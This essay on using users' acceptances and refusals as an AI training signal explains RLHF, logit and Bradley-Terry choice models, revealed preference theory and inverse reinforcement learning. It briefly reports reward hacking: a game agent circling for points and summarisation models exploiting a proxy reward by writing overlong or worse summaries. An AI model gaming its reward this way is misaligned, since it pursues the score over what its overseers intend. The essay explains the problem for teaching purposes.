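# Learning what people want from what they choose: acceptances and refusals as a training signal for AI

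## Three ways to tell an AI system what people want

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of human writing, but this ability alone does not make the program useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 returned three more story assignments. This is a plausible continuation of a web page, but it is useless as an answer.

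Developers therefore train the model further, which requires evidence of what people want from it. Some of that evidence now comes from which of the system's suggestions users accept or pass over, and from what they keep or undo.

A coding assistant shows how such evidence arises. While a programmer types, the assistant displays a suggested line, which the programmer can insert with a single key or ignore. Cursor Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, works like this. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the model behind it handles over 400 million requests a day, since it runs at every keystroke and displays a suggestion whenever its confidence is high enough. Inserting the line is an acceptance. Passing it over is a refusal. (When the system itself declines to do what someone asks, the term is "model refusal".)

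### Policy and reward

At every moment the assistant must choose a line to show or show nothing. Its policy is the rule it uses to get from the situation (the code on the screen, the position of the cursor) to an output. In a language model, the policy consists of millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training changes the policy by changing them.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy using a reward, a number that the developer's procedure assigns to each output. The policy produces varied outputs, the procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, the average reward rises.

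Whether anything else improves depends on how well the developer chose the reward. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes an agent trained on the score in CoastRunners, a racing game, that learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead of finishing the race. Raising the reward in a way that doesn't serve its intended purpose is called reward hacking. Games at least come with a score, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a reward down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg, where the reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings. A clear explanation or a kind tone of voice is no easier to put into a formula.

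### Choice, preference and welfare

"What people want" can mean what they choose, what they prefer, or what is good for them, and the three can differ in a single decision. Suppose a programmer accepts a line of code suggested by an AI assistant. The log records this choice. The programmer might have preferred a tidier version, but the assistant did not offer one and the untidy line saved some typing. The line may also contain a security flaw that lets a stranger read the customer database, in which case accepting it was bad for the programmer and worse for the customers.

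Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from what someone chose while other options were available, and there is a theory of when that inference is sound. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* calls the difficulty of working back from behaviour to preference the "inversion problem". In one of its examples, a smart pantry observes that someone eats Doritos whenever they are available and infers that this person prefers them. The person may prefer healthier food but eat the Doritos out of habit. Another example concerns doctors, whose prescribing changes over the day as they tire. A system that learned equally from all their decisions would treat the effects of fatigue as medical judgement.

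People's preferences can also be a poor guide to their welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* notes that people want things that harm them because they do not know the effects, are addicted, or give the future far too little weight. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the smaller example of a click on a link that neither benefits the person nor reflects their values.

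Examples like these show that the gaps exist, but not how wide they usually are, and the width surely varies with the setting. A programmer who inserts a line and runs the program a minute later learns a good deal about whether the choice was good, while someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a pension may not find out for thirty years.

### Benchmarks, annotators and users

Developers have three main sources of feedback about a model's outputs.

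A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. For a coding assistant, it might be a few hundred programming problems, scored by the share for which the model's code passes automatic checks. Benchmarks can also test matters closer to values, such as political even-handedness. Anthropic (2026) tests this in its Claude models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, where both requests in a pair ask for the same thing from opposite political sides. Another Claude model then grades whether the two answers match in depth and quality. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, scored 97.9% when developers' software reached it directly. Anyone with the questions and the scoring rule can repeat such a test on the next model and compare the results. But the benchmark's makers decide what to ask and what counts as a good answer, and their questions may be very different from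 what users ask. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question-answering, which public test sets favoured because software can score them easily, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Benchmarks have become much broader since 2022, as the even-handedness test shows, though their makers still choose the questions.

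An annotated preference is a judgement about which of two outputs is better, made by someone the developer asks or pays to compare them. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as with two poems about the same goldfish. Annotators can usually tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write the better one themselves. Companies buy these judgements from specialist vendors. Lambert says a typical contract costs about $500,000, and the buyer discards much of the first batches while the two sides work out what they want. In the coding example, a hired programmer would read two candidate lines for a stranger's file and mark the better one. The programmer would see both options, have as much time as the job allows, and never have to maintain the result. Annotators can also be unpaid. When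 ChatGPT shows an ordinary user two answers and asks which is better, the user's choice is an annotated preference because it answers a request to compare.

A behavioural signal is any record of what users do that a developer uses as feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, Meta, 2025) lists several for a chatbot: a thumbs up or down, whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the user's next message, and whether the user returns the next day. For the coding assistant, the signals are whether the user accepts or refuses the suggested line, and perhaps whether that line is still in the file a week later. These records come from the people the system is for, while they do their own work. Most require no extra effort from the user, and they accumulate at a rate no team of annotators could match.

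Behavioural data are also harder to interpret than comparisons. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two difficulties. The data lack definite negatives, and they suffer from selection bias because some responses are more likely than others to draw any reaction. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on roughly one message in a thousand, which does not imply that they disliked the other 999. A programmer who types past a suggestion may have judged it wrong or may have been looking at the keyboard, and the log records a refusal in both cases.

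### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF, is the established way of turning human judgements into a reward. It has three steps.

1. The model produces two or more outputs for the same request, and people say which they think is better.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Given any output, it returns a single score.
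3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output the policy tries, which can mean thousands of hours of activity. Paying people to watch all of it would be too expensive, so a reward model predicts their feedback and scores the outputs in their place.

Christiano and colleagues made the method work at scale in 2017, on simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which showed the better behaviour, taking three to five seconds over a typical pair. The team asked for comparisons because people gave them far more consistently than they gave absolute scores. To get from comparisons to scores, the team assumed that the chance of someone preferring clip A to clip B depends on the rewards *r* of the two clips:

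$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A is one point ahead, it gives about 73%, and if A is three points ahead, about 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every clip's reward changes nothing. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the predicted chances match the contractors' answers as closely as possible.

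With 700 such comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots that trained on the true reward. A one-legged simulated robot also learned to do backflips, for which the team had no reward formula, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. When the team collected comparisons only at the start of training and then stopped updating the reward model, the policy sometimes drifted into behaviour that the reward model scored well but the comparisons had never covered. In the game Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies went on without end.

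OpenAI then applied the method to language. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that annotators tended to prefer longer summaries, so the trained models wrote summaries of the greatest length allowed. OpenAI calls the reward model "only a proxy for human preferences", and tested what happened as it trained models further to raise their reward model scores. Annotators judged the summaries better after moderate training but worse after further training, even though the reward model still scored them highly.

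Ouyang and colleagues extended RLHF in 2022 from summaries to the full range of requests that OpenAI's customers were sending. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which gave the policy a starting point. They then ranked four to nine outputs for each request, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained the policy against it, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point to guard against the kind of overshoot seen with the summaries. The annotators preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

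Those percentages measure annotators' judgements, not whether the customers who wrote the requests were equally pleased. Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues describe the annotators as mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States or Southeast Asia. The annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, worked from instructions written by OpenAI's researchers, and could not see the setting in which a customer had typed a request. Ouyang and colleagues say they are not claiming that these people were the right source of preferences.

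Developers now use RLHF alongside other kinds of training. When software can check whether an answer is right, as with a sum or a program that must pass a test, they can use the result of the check as the reward. For everything else, the reward still has to come from human judgement, and the question of whose judgement to use is still open.

### The case for counting choices

A developer can instead learn what people want by observing users. The developer can fit the reward model to users' reactions instead of annotators' comparisons, as Meta did, or use each acceptance or refusal directly as the reward, as Cursor did. Both methods reflect a general proposal that people's acceptances and refusals, taken together, measure what they want better than test scores or hired judges do.

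Han and colleagues want to move from "human feedback" to "user feedback" because, they argue, RLHF aims at preferences that researchers have defined, when the true objective is to be useful to the people who talk to the model. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor write that, in training their coding agent, they found it much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it. They also think real users with work to finish are harder to fool than a benchmark. A better score must mean a better model, they reason, "if our reward truly captures what users want". That is a large assumption, and both groups have reason to hope it holds, since they work for companies that train on their own users. Han and colleagues do, however, call their signals practical proxies and not a direct measure of satisfaction.

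The proposal requires only that choices be a better record of what people want than the alternatives, each of which has faults. It also relies on the sum of many choices. A single keystroke is weak evidence, since the programmer may have been tired or distracted, but such accidents can average out over millions of suggestions. Consistent errors in one direction do not average out, however much data a company collects, and the two main doubts about the proposal concern such errors. First, people often choose without knowing the consequences, so a programmer who cannot see the security flaw in a suggested line will insert it as readily as a sound one. Second, people choose from what they can get and afford, so someone with no better tool may accept a line that a better-equipped colleague would refuse, and that acceptance will look the same in the log as any other.

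## What a set of choices can show about preferences

Economists were inferring what people want from their behaviour long before software recorded it. Revealed preference theory, which describes when this inference works, deals with an unusually simple case in which the data are one buyer's purchases and the prices at the time of each. An exact test can then show whether a single set of preferences could explain all the purchases. Even if the purchases pass the test, most of the buyer's preferences can remain unknown.

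The economist Paul Samuelson started revealed preference theory in 1938. At the time, economists explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction buyers get from what they buy, which nobody knew how to measure. As Beck recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), Samuelson wanted to clear away the "last vestiges of utility analysis" and derive the same predictions from conditions on choices alone. His condition did not yield all of those predictions. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker added what was missing, showing that the two theories have the same implications for what people buy.

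### From purchases to a ranking

A bundle is a list of quantities. If the goods are loaves and cheeses, (4,1) means four loaves and one cheese, and at prices (2,1) it costs 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9. The symbol *pᵗ* stands for the prices at purchase number *t*, *xᵗ* for the bundle the buyer took, and *pᵗ·x* for the cost of any bundle *x* at those prices.

The bundle *xᵗ* is "directly revealed preferred" to *x* if *x* would have cost no more:

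$$p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot x$$

The buyer could have had *x* but took *xᵗ*, so the buyer likes *xᵗ* at least as much as *x*. If *x* would have cost strictly less, the buyer must prefer *xᵗ*, because a buyer who liked *x* just as much could have bought it and spent the change on a little more of something. The survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) treats this second inference as the basis of the whole field.

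Samuelson's condition is now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under it, two different bundles cannot each be directly revealed preferred to the other. Two purchases can be enough to violate it.

| Prices | Cost of (4,1) | Cost of (1,4) | The buyer takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | 9 | 6 | (4,1) |
| (1,2) | 6 | 9 | (1,4) |

On each occasion the buyer paid 9 for one bundle and passed over the other at 6. The first purchase implies that the buyer ranks (4,1) above (1,4), and the second implies the reverse, so no single ranking can fit both. The buyer also bought mostly loaves when loaves were expensive and mostly cheese when cheese was expensive, which looks odd even without the theory.

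The weak axiom compares bundles two at a time, so a set of choices can satisfy it and still be contradictory across three or more bundles. Suppose there are three goods and the bundles are A = (2,0,2), B = (2,2,0) and C = (0,2,2).

| Prices | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | The buyer takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2,3) | 8 | 6 | 10 | A |
| (3,1,2) | 10 | 8 | 6 | B |
| (2,3,1) | 6 | 10 | 8 | C |

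No two of these purchases conflict. For example, the buyer couldn't afford C when they bought A, so buying A doesn't show that they prefer it to C. But together, the three purchases rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such circles. A bundle is "revealed preferred" to another, without the "directly", if a chain of direct comparisons leads from it to the other. GARP requires that whenever *xᵗ* is revealed preferred to *xˢ* in this wider sense,

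$$p^s \cdot x^s \le p^s \cdot x^t$$

In words, if the chain ranks *xᵗ* at least as high as *xˢ*, then *xᵗ* must not have cost less than *xˢ* when the buyer chose *xˢ*. The choices in the table violate this condition because a chain runs from A through B to C, but A cost 6 on the day the buyer paid 8 for C. GARP permits ties, so a buyer who is indifferent between two bundles that cost the same can choose either one on different days.

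### Afriat's theorem

In the modern theory, a utility function is just a way of writing down a ranking. It gives every bundle a number, and bundles the buyer likes more get higher numbers. To explain a list of purchases, the function has to give the bundle chosen in each purchase at least as high a number as any other bundle within the budget.

A buyer whose purchases contain no circles might seem to need more than that to count as maximising utility. A utility function covers every possible bundle, including the countless ones that the buyer never took, and it has to fit all the purchases at once. The economist Sydney Afriat showed that nothing more is needed, in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964), which appeared as a journal article in 1967. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, credit Afriat with the first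 conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for a finite set of purchases. In its usual modern form, the theorem makes three statements equivalent:

1. Some utility function explains all the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers *Uᵗ* and positive numbers *λᵗ*, one of each for every purchase, such that for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*

$$U^s \le U^t + \lambda^t \, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$$

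The first statement needs a condition, because a function that gave every bundle the same number would fit any purchases. The theorem therefore considers only functions under which the buyer would always like a little more of something.

*Uᵗ* is the utility of the bundle in purchase *t*, and *λᵗ* is the utility of one more unit of money at that moment. The last term in each inequality is the extra cost of *xˢ* over *xᵗ*, converted into utility. So *xˢ* can be better than *xᵗ* by at most what the extra money was worth to the buyer, and if *xˢ* was cheaper, it has to be worse.

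For the loaves and cheeses, each bundle cost 3 less than the one that the buyer took, which gives

$$U^2 \le U^1 - 3\lambda^1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad U^1 \le U^2 - 3\lambda^2$$

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3(*λ*¹ + *λ*²). This is impossible because both *λ*s are positive, so no utility function explains the two purchases.

When the numbers exist, they also define a utility function that explains every purchase in the list. Its value at any bundle *x*, including one the buyer never bought, is the smallest value of *Uᵗ* + *λᵗ pᵗ*·(*x* − *xᵗ*) across all purchases *t*.

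Utility can't be observed, but the theorem lets a computer check whether any utility function fits a set of purchases. The check uses a finite number of comparisons to find which bundles were affordable at each purchase, then follows the chains of preference to see whether any form a circle. *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) built on this to test purchase data and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility. The older practice was to pick a formula, fit it to the data and test whether the fitted numbers were consistent with the theory. If they were not, the buyer might have been inconsistent, or the economist might have picked the wrong formula. A GARP test assumes no formula, so a wrong one can't be the reason the data fail.

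### How large an inconsistency is

Real buyers rarely pass an exact test of maximising behaviour. In *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, Varian (1990) did not find this very interesting, since nobody expects people to maximise perfectly and a strict test will always detect their departures given enough data. It is more useful to measure how much those departures cost them, and Varian took his measure of this from Afriat.

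Choose a number *e* between 0 and 1, and count *xᵗ* as directly revealed preferred to *x* only if

$$e \, (p^t \cdot x^t) \ge p^t \cdot x$$

With *e* = 1, this is the original definition. With *e* = 0.9, passing over a bundle counts as evidence against it only if it was at least 10% cheaper than the one the buyer chose. Lowering *e* discards more comparisons, starting with those closest in price, and at *e* = 0 none remain. Afriat's efficiency index is the highest *e* at which the remaining comparisons do not contradict one another.

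In the example, the buyer spent 9 and the other bundle cost 6, so a comparison counts only if 9*e* ≥ 6, or *e* ≥ 2/3. For any higher value, both comparisons count and they conflict. At exactly 2/3 they are a tie, which GARP permits, so the index is 2/3. With a longer list of purchases, a computer finds the index by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Here it would try 1 (conflict), 1/2 (no conflict), 3/4 (conflict), 5/8 (no conflict), and so on, approaching 2/3.

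The index measures wasted money. Suppose the buyer likes (1,4) at least as much as (4,1). Then in the first purchase the buyer spent 9 on something no better than 6 would have bought, wasting a third of the money. If the buyer instead likes (4,1) at least as much as (1,4), the second purchase wasted a third. So whatever the buyer's preferences are, provided they stayed the same, at least one purchase wasted at least a third of the money. Varian suggests 5% as a reasonable line between small and large departures, though the right figure depends on the problem.

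One very bad purchase among a thousand sensible ones can pull down a single index for the whole list. Varian also describes a version with a separate index for each purchase, which is much harder to compute but shows which purchases are inconsistent with the rest. A low figure in either version could come from carelessness, a change of taste or a mistake in the price records, and the index doesn't show which. Models of noisy choice allow for error from the start, but they also need further assumptions to tell these causes apart.

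### What consistent choices leave open

A more sensible shopper with a budget of 9 buys mostly whichever good is cheaper, choosing (1,7) at prices (2,1) and (7,1) at prices (1,2). Each time, the other bundle would have cost 15. The two purchases pass every test because the shopper could not afford the other bundle either time.

For the same reason, they leave open which of the two the shopper prefers. If both *λ*s are set to 1, Afriat's inequalities require only that *U*¹ and *U*² differ by no more than 6. The pairs (5,0), (0,5) and (0,0) all satisfy them. The three resulting utility functions fit the data perfectly, but one ranks (1,7) higher, another ranks (7,1) higher and the third ranks them equally. Economists call it a failure of identification when the data cannot single out one answer. More purchases of the same two kinds would not change that. To reveal a preference, the shopper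 would have to choose when both bundles were affordable, or make other purchases that link the two by a chain.

Choices can reveal the order of a person's preferences without showing how strong they are. Doubling every utility, or squaring them all if they are positive, would not change any choice. A buyer who slightly prefers tea to coffee and a buyer who detests coffee will both buy tea when the two cost the same. The reward model of Christiano and colleagues does estimate how far apart clips are in reward, but only by adding the assumption that people choose less consistently between clips whose rewards are close.

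A set of choices can also fail to reveal the shape of the preferences behind it. Polisson and Renou call it a "curious" feature of Afriat's result that whenever some utility function fits a finite set of purchases, a concave one does too. Under a concave function, a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. A finite record of purchases at ordinary prices therefore cannot rule out that people like mixtures, even though some surely prefer all of one thing to half of each.

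Passing the test may also mean very little. If a buyer's income doubles while prices stay the same, and the buyer spends all of it each time, the two purchases cannot conflict, even if the buyer chose them at random. The buyer could still afford the old bundle after the rise, but could not have afforded the new one before it.

The test assumes that preferences stay the same from the first purchase to the last. Someone who acquires a taste for cheese in March will seem to contradict in April what they chose in February. The pattern of violations can sometimes help identify such a change. Varian gives the parallel case of a firm whose records suggest that it would have done better with choices it made only later. The firm may have been learning, and those choices may not have been possible earlier. The test also assumes that the economist knows what was on offer. If the shop had sold out of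 the cheaper bundle, a buyer who went home without it revealed nothing about whether they wanted it.

A log of acceptances shows less about preferences than a shopper's receipts do. When a programmer inserts line A, the choice directly reveals a preference for A over whatever the programmer would otherwise have done, usually typing something. If the programmer also inserts line B at a similar spot another day, both lines beat typing, but the log does not rank A against B. It can rank them only indirectly, when the programmer accepts one and refuses the other. If the programmer accepts A and refuses B, then A ranks at least as high as typing, which ranks at least as high as B. This holds only if typing was the same alternative on both days. A programmer who knew the answer on Tuesday and was stuck on Wednesday had a different alternative each day, but the log would record choosing either one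 as a refusal.

### The last apple

Price and quantity describe a purchase clearly, such as one loaf at a price of 2, but most choices have no such obvious description. The economist Amartya Sen turned this difficulty into a general objection.

A dinner guest would like the last apple in the fruit basket but takes nothing, because taking the last one is rude. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. If *x* is taking nothing, *y* is the first apple and *z* is the second, the guest chooses *x* from the menu {*x*, *y*} and *y* from {*x*, *y*, *z*}. Both *x* and *y* were available each time, so the choices break the weak axiom, just as the loaves and cheeses did. But the guest isn't confused, and chooses differently because taking *y* is rude only when it is the last apple.

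People can also learn something from the menu itself. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea. If the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, the same person would have gone home, because the offer would have changed their view of the host and of what having tea there would involve.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused". Unlike two statements, two acts can contradict each other only given some account of what the person was trying to do. That account has to come from outside the choices, from the person's "objectives, values, or norms".

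Describing the options more fully can remove the contradiction. If taking the last apple and taking one apple of two are different options, the guest never chooses between them. But the same method can remove any contradiction. The choices of loaves and cheeses also become consistent if "four loaves on Monday" and "four loaves on Thursday" are different options. If any difference between two situations may count, no set of choices can violate GARP, so someone has to decide which differences matter. Politeness seems a good reason to separate the two apples, and the day of the week a poor reason to separate the loaves, but that judgement depends on knowledge of people and dinners that the record of choices doesn't contain.

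Developers who train on acceptances make the same judgement when they decide what to log. Suppose a programmer accepts a quick fix in a script that will run once and refuses the same fix in a bank's payment system. The programmer looks inconsistent if the log records only the suggested line and the response, but careful if it also records what the file is for.

### Two readings of "preference"

Even when a set of choices passes the test and the description of the options is sound, people disagree about what the resulting preferences are. On the behavioural reading, "she prefers A to B" means that she takes A, or would take it, when both are available. On the mental reading, it describes a state of mind that helps cause her choice. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that the behavioural reading remains common among economists, but that most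 philosophers who write on the subject reject it.

In the philosopher Daniel Hausman's well-known version of the mental reading, a preference is a total comparative evaluation. A person prefers A to B if they judge A better after considering everything they think is relevant. Beck separates this dispute about what "preference" means from a dispute about evidence, which is whether economists should study only choices and ignore what people say about themselves. Someone could hold that preferences are states of mind and still think that choices are the best evidence of them.

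Sen argued against the behavioural reading as early as *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), and the apple example supports his objection. The guest's choices form a sensible pattern only once an observer sorts them by the guest's concern for manners. If a preference were only a pattern in choices, the observer should be able to find that pattern without knowing what the guest cares about.

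Hausman (2000) argues in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* that the concept of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. The problem is easy to see in game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A seller who names a price wants the buyer to accept, and that wish explains the price. But only the buyer chooses between accepting and walking away. If preferences were only patterns in a person's own choices, the seller would have no preference between a sale and no sale, and the theory of bargaining would lack the preferences it starts from.

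Critics also point out that choices depend on beliefs. In an example Beck takes from Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream, so the choice does not reveal a taste for wasabi. Another complaint is that the behavioural reading makes explanations empty. If preferring the vegetarian dish just means choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it.

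Defenders have answers to both complaints. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that beliefs matter but includes them in the description of the options. Sam chose something Sam believed was avocado cream, and the preference can still be a pattern in choices among options described this way. Vredenburgh's *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2020) replies that the complaint about explanation relies on the wrong view of what an explanation is. On a unificationist view, a scientist can explain an event without naming its cause, by showing that it belongs to a pattern that covers many others. One vegetarian lunch, for example, can be explained as part of a long run of similar meals.

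Thoma's positive case starts from the different ways people decide. They act from habit, on impulse, out of duty and sometimes after long thought. Economists can apply the same theory to all of these as long as they don't tie the word "preference" to one kind of mental process. They have also applied it to rats and pigeons.

In the more original part of Thoma's argument, someone drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To make the two choices consistent, an economist has to say she has preferences over detailed options such as "coffee on a day without an important meeting". Thoma doubts that the drinker has such options in mind on an ordinary morning, when she wants coffee and doesn't think about meetings at all. The preferences that fit her behaviour are therefore more detailed than her actual mental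 states, which are about simple things such as taste and nerves. Thoma thinks economists should first find whatever preferences fit the behaviour, and then ask which mental states would account for them.

According to Thoma's *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Hausman answers that all such models are idealisations and an economist may ignore the meeting when it makes no difference to the problem at hand. Thoma agrees that this often works, but sees no guarantee that people have real attitudes at the level of detail needed to fit their choices.

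Beck thinks economists can get the benefits Thoma claims for the behavioural reading without adopting it. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, such as combining with beliefs to produce choices, and very different mechanisms can fill that role in a person and a pigeon. An economist can therefore call preferences mental without taking a position on how the mind works. Guala, another philosopher of economics, rejects both standard readings and treats preferences as dispositions that depend on belief. A preference for coffee would then be a tendency to choose it in the right circumstances, much as fragility is a tendency to break.

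Thoma's approach suits forecasting. A company that wants to know which suggestions users will insert next week can look for patterns in the log without asking what users had in mind. But the case for training on acceptances is that they measure what people want better than benchmarks or annotators do. If "users prefer these suggestions" only means that users take them, it is true by definition and does not support that case. On its own, Thoma's approach does not support it either, because inferring what people want from a pattern of choices requires further evidence. Neither reading settles whether those wants deserve to be satisfied.

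## Inferring a reward from inconsistent choices

People often change their answers when they face the same choice again. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often this happens with a hard moral question. Participants read about two hypothetical patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. The patients could differ in eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinks per day before diagnosis. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and six pairs came up twice in every session, with the details shuffled so participants would not recognise them. Among the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, answers to the repeated pairs changed about 6 to 20% of the time. Answers changed least when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

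The exact tests of revealed preference can only treat such a reversal as a tie or a contradiction. Systems that learn from choices have to allow for inconsistency, so they assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. How often someone picks an option is then evidence of how strongly they prefer it. A person who takes A over B nine times in ten seems to have a stronger preference than one who does so six times in ten, though this holds only if both choose with equal care.

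### The logit rule

The usual version of the assumption comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who published it in 1959. Suppose someone chooses repeatedly from A, B and C, and takes A half the time, B a third and C a sixth. They take A 1.5 times as often as B. Under Luce's axiom, this ratio stays the same in every set of options that contains both. If C is removed, the person takes A 3/5 of the time and B 2/5, so the ratio is still 1.5. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

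A formula follows from it. Give each option *x* a weight *v*(*x*), equal to the number of times the person takes *x* for each time they take C. Here the weights are 3, 2 and 1. Because the ratios are the same on every menu, the chance of taking an option is always proportional to its weight. The chances on a menu *S* must also add up to one, so

$$P(x \text{ from } S) = \frac{v(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} v(y)}$$

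Every positive number is *e* raised to some power, so *v*(*x*) can stand for *e* to the power *b u*(*x*), where *u*(*x*) is the value of the option to the person and *b* is a positive constant. Substituting this gives the logit rule:

$$P(x \text{ from } S) = \frac{e^{b\,u(x)}}{\sum_{y \in S} e^{b\,u(y)}}$$

With only two options, dividing the top and bottom by the top leaves

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b\,(u(x) - u(y))}}$$

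This is the Bradley-Terry model. With *b* = 1, it is the formula that Christiano and colleagues used to turn comparisons of clips into rewards.

Economists derive the same rule from different assumptions. *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) splits each option's value into a part the researcher knows and a part the researcher treats as random. The person always chooses the option with the highest total. If the random parts are independent and follow an extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities follow the logit rule. Daniel McFadden showed in 1974 that the logit rule also implies that distribution. In this model, the person may be perfectly consistent, and the randomness represents whatever the researcher can't see.

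Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the logit rule in a third way in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They suppose that people settle for options that fall short of the best by some average amount, and they then choose the probabilities that assume as little else as possible. People who settle for less have a lower *b*.

Luce's axiom fails in some ordinary cases. Suppose a programmer is equally likely to insert suggestion A or keep typing, and the assistant adds a second suggestion that differs from A only in a variable name. All three options have the same value, so under the logit rule the chance of typing falls from a half to a third. A real programmer would probably still type half the time and divide the other half between the two near-copies. The axiom can also fail when the choices come from people with different tastes, as *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) points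 out.

### What an acceptance rate fixes

An offer that someone can take or leave is a menu of two. The person can have the offer, with value *u*, or the outside option, with value *u*₀, which is whatever they have if they refuse. The two-option formula becomes

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b\,(u - u_0)}}$$

When the offer and the outside option are worth the same, the person accepts half the time. The constant *b*, called the rationality parameter, sets how sharply the acceptance rate responds to a difference in value. At *b* = 0, the person accepts half of all offers, however good or bad. As *b* grows, the person comes closer to always taking the better option.

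Suppose a programmer accepts 80% of the suggestions of a certain kind. Solving the formula for the exponent gives

$$b\,(u - u_0) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

The acceptance rate fixes this product and nothing else. Very different programmers could have produced it:

| Rationality parameter *b* | Advantage of the offer, *u* − *u*₀ | What the programmer is like |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 | Careless, and gains a lot from the suggestions |
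| 1 | 1.39 | In between |
| 5 | 0.28 | Careful, and gains very little |

A million more suggestions would make the 80% figure more precise but wouldn't show which row is right. The advantage is also ambiguous, since the same difference can come from a good offer or a poor outside option.

Analysts usually set *b* to 1. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory, does this but warns that a parameter still exists even if the data cannot identify it. The convention is harmless for one person, because it only measures their values in units of their own noise, but it can make comparisons between people misleading. The first and last programmers in the table, for example, would appear to gain equally from the assistant.

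Comparisons within one person are safer. If a programmer accepts suggestions of type A 80% of the time and type B 60% of the time, the products of *b* and the advantage over typing are 1.39 and 0.41. Type A's advantage is therefore about 3.4 times type B's, whatever *b* is, as long as *b* and the outside option are the same in both cases. If the developer also charged for each suggestion and varied the price, they could estimate *b* on a scale of cents from the fall in acceptances per extra cent, and then calculate the offer's advantage.

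The kidney study illustrates the same ambiguity. In the logit model, someone who gives their usual answer 94% of the time has a product of 2.75, and someone who gives it 80% of the time has a product of 1.39. The lower figure could come from a closer decision or from less careful choosing. Keswani and colleagues found that participants answered less consistently on pairs that a model of their other answers rated as close, as the logit rule predicts. But participants who responded more slowly or weighed more features were also less consistent, even after accounting for closeness, so using one value of *b* for everyone would probably be wrong.

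### Working back from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain someone's behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a lot of a given reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem for optimal behaviour and described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal.

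Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Someone who cycles to work along the canal every day may want the scenery, the quiet or the shortest route. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because every route is then equally good. Early methods chose the reward that made the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later methods apply the logit rule to whole sequences of actions, which assumes that the cyclist takes better routes more often and worse ones occasionally.

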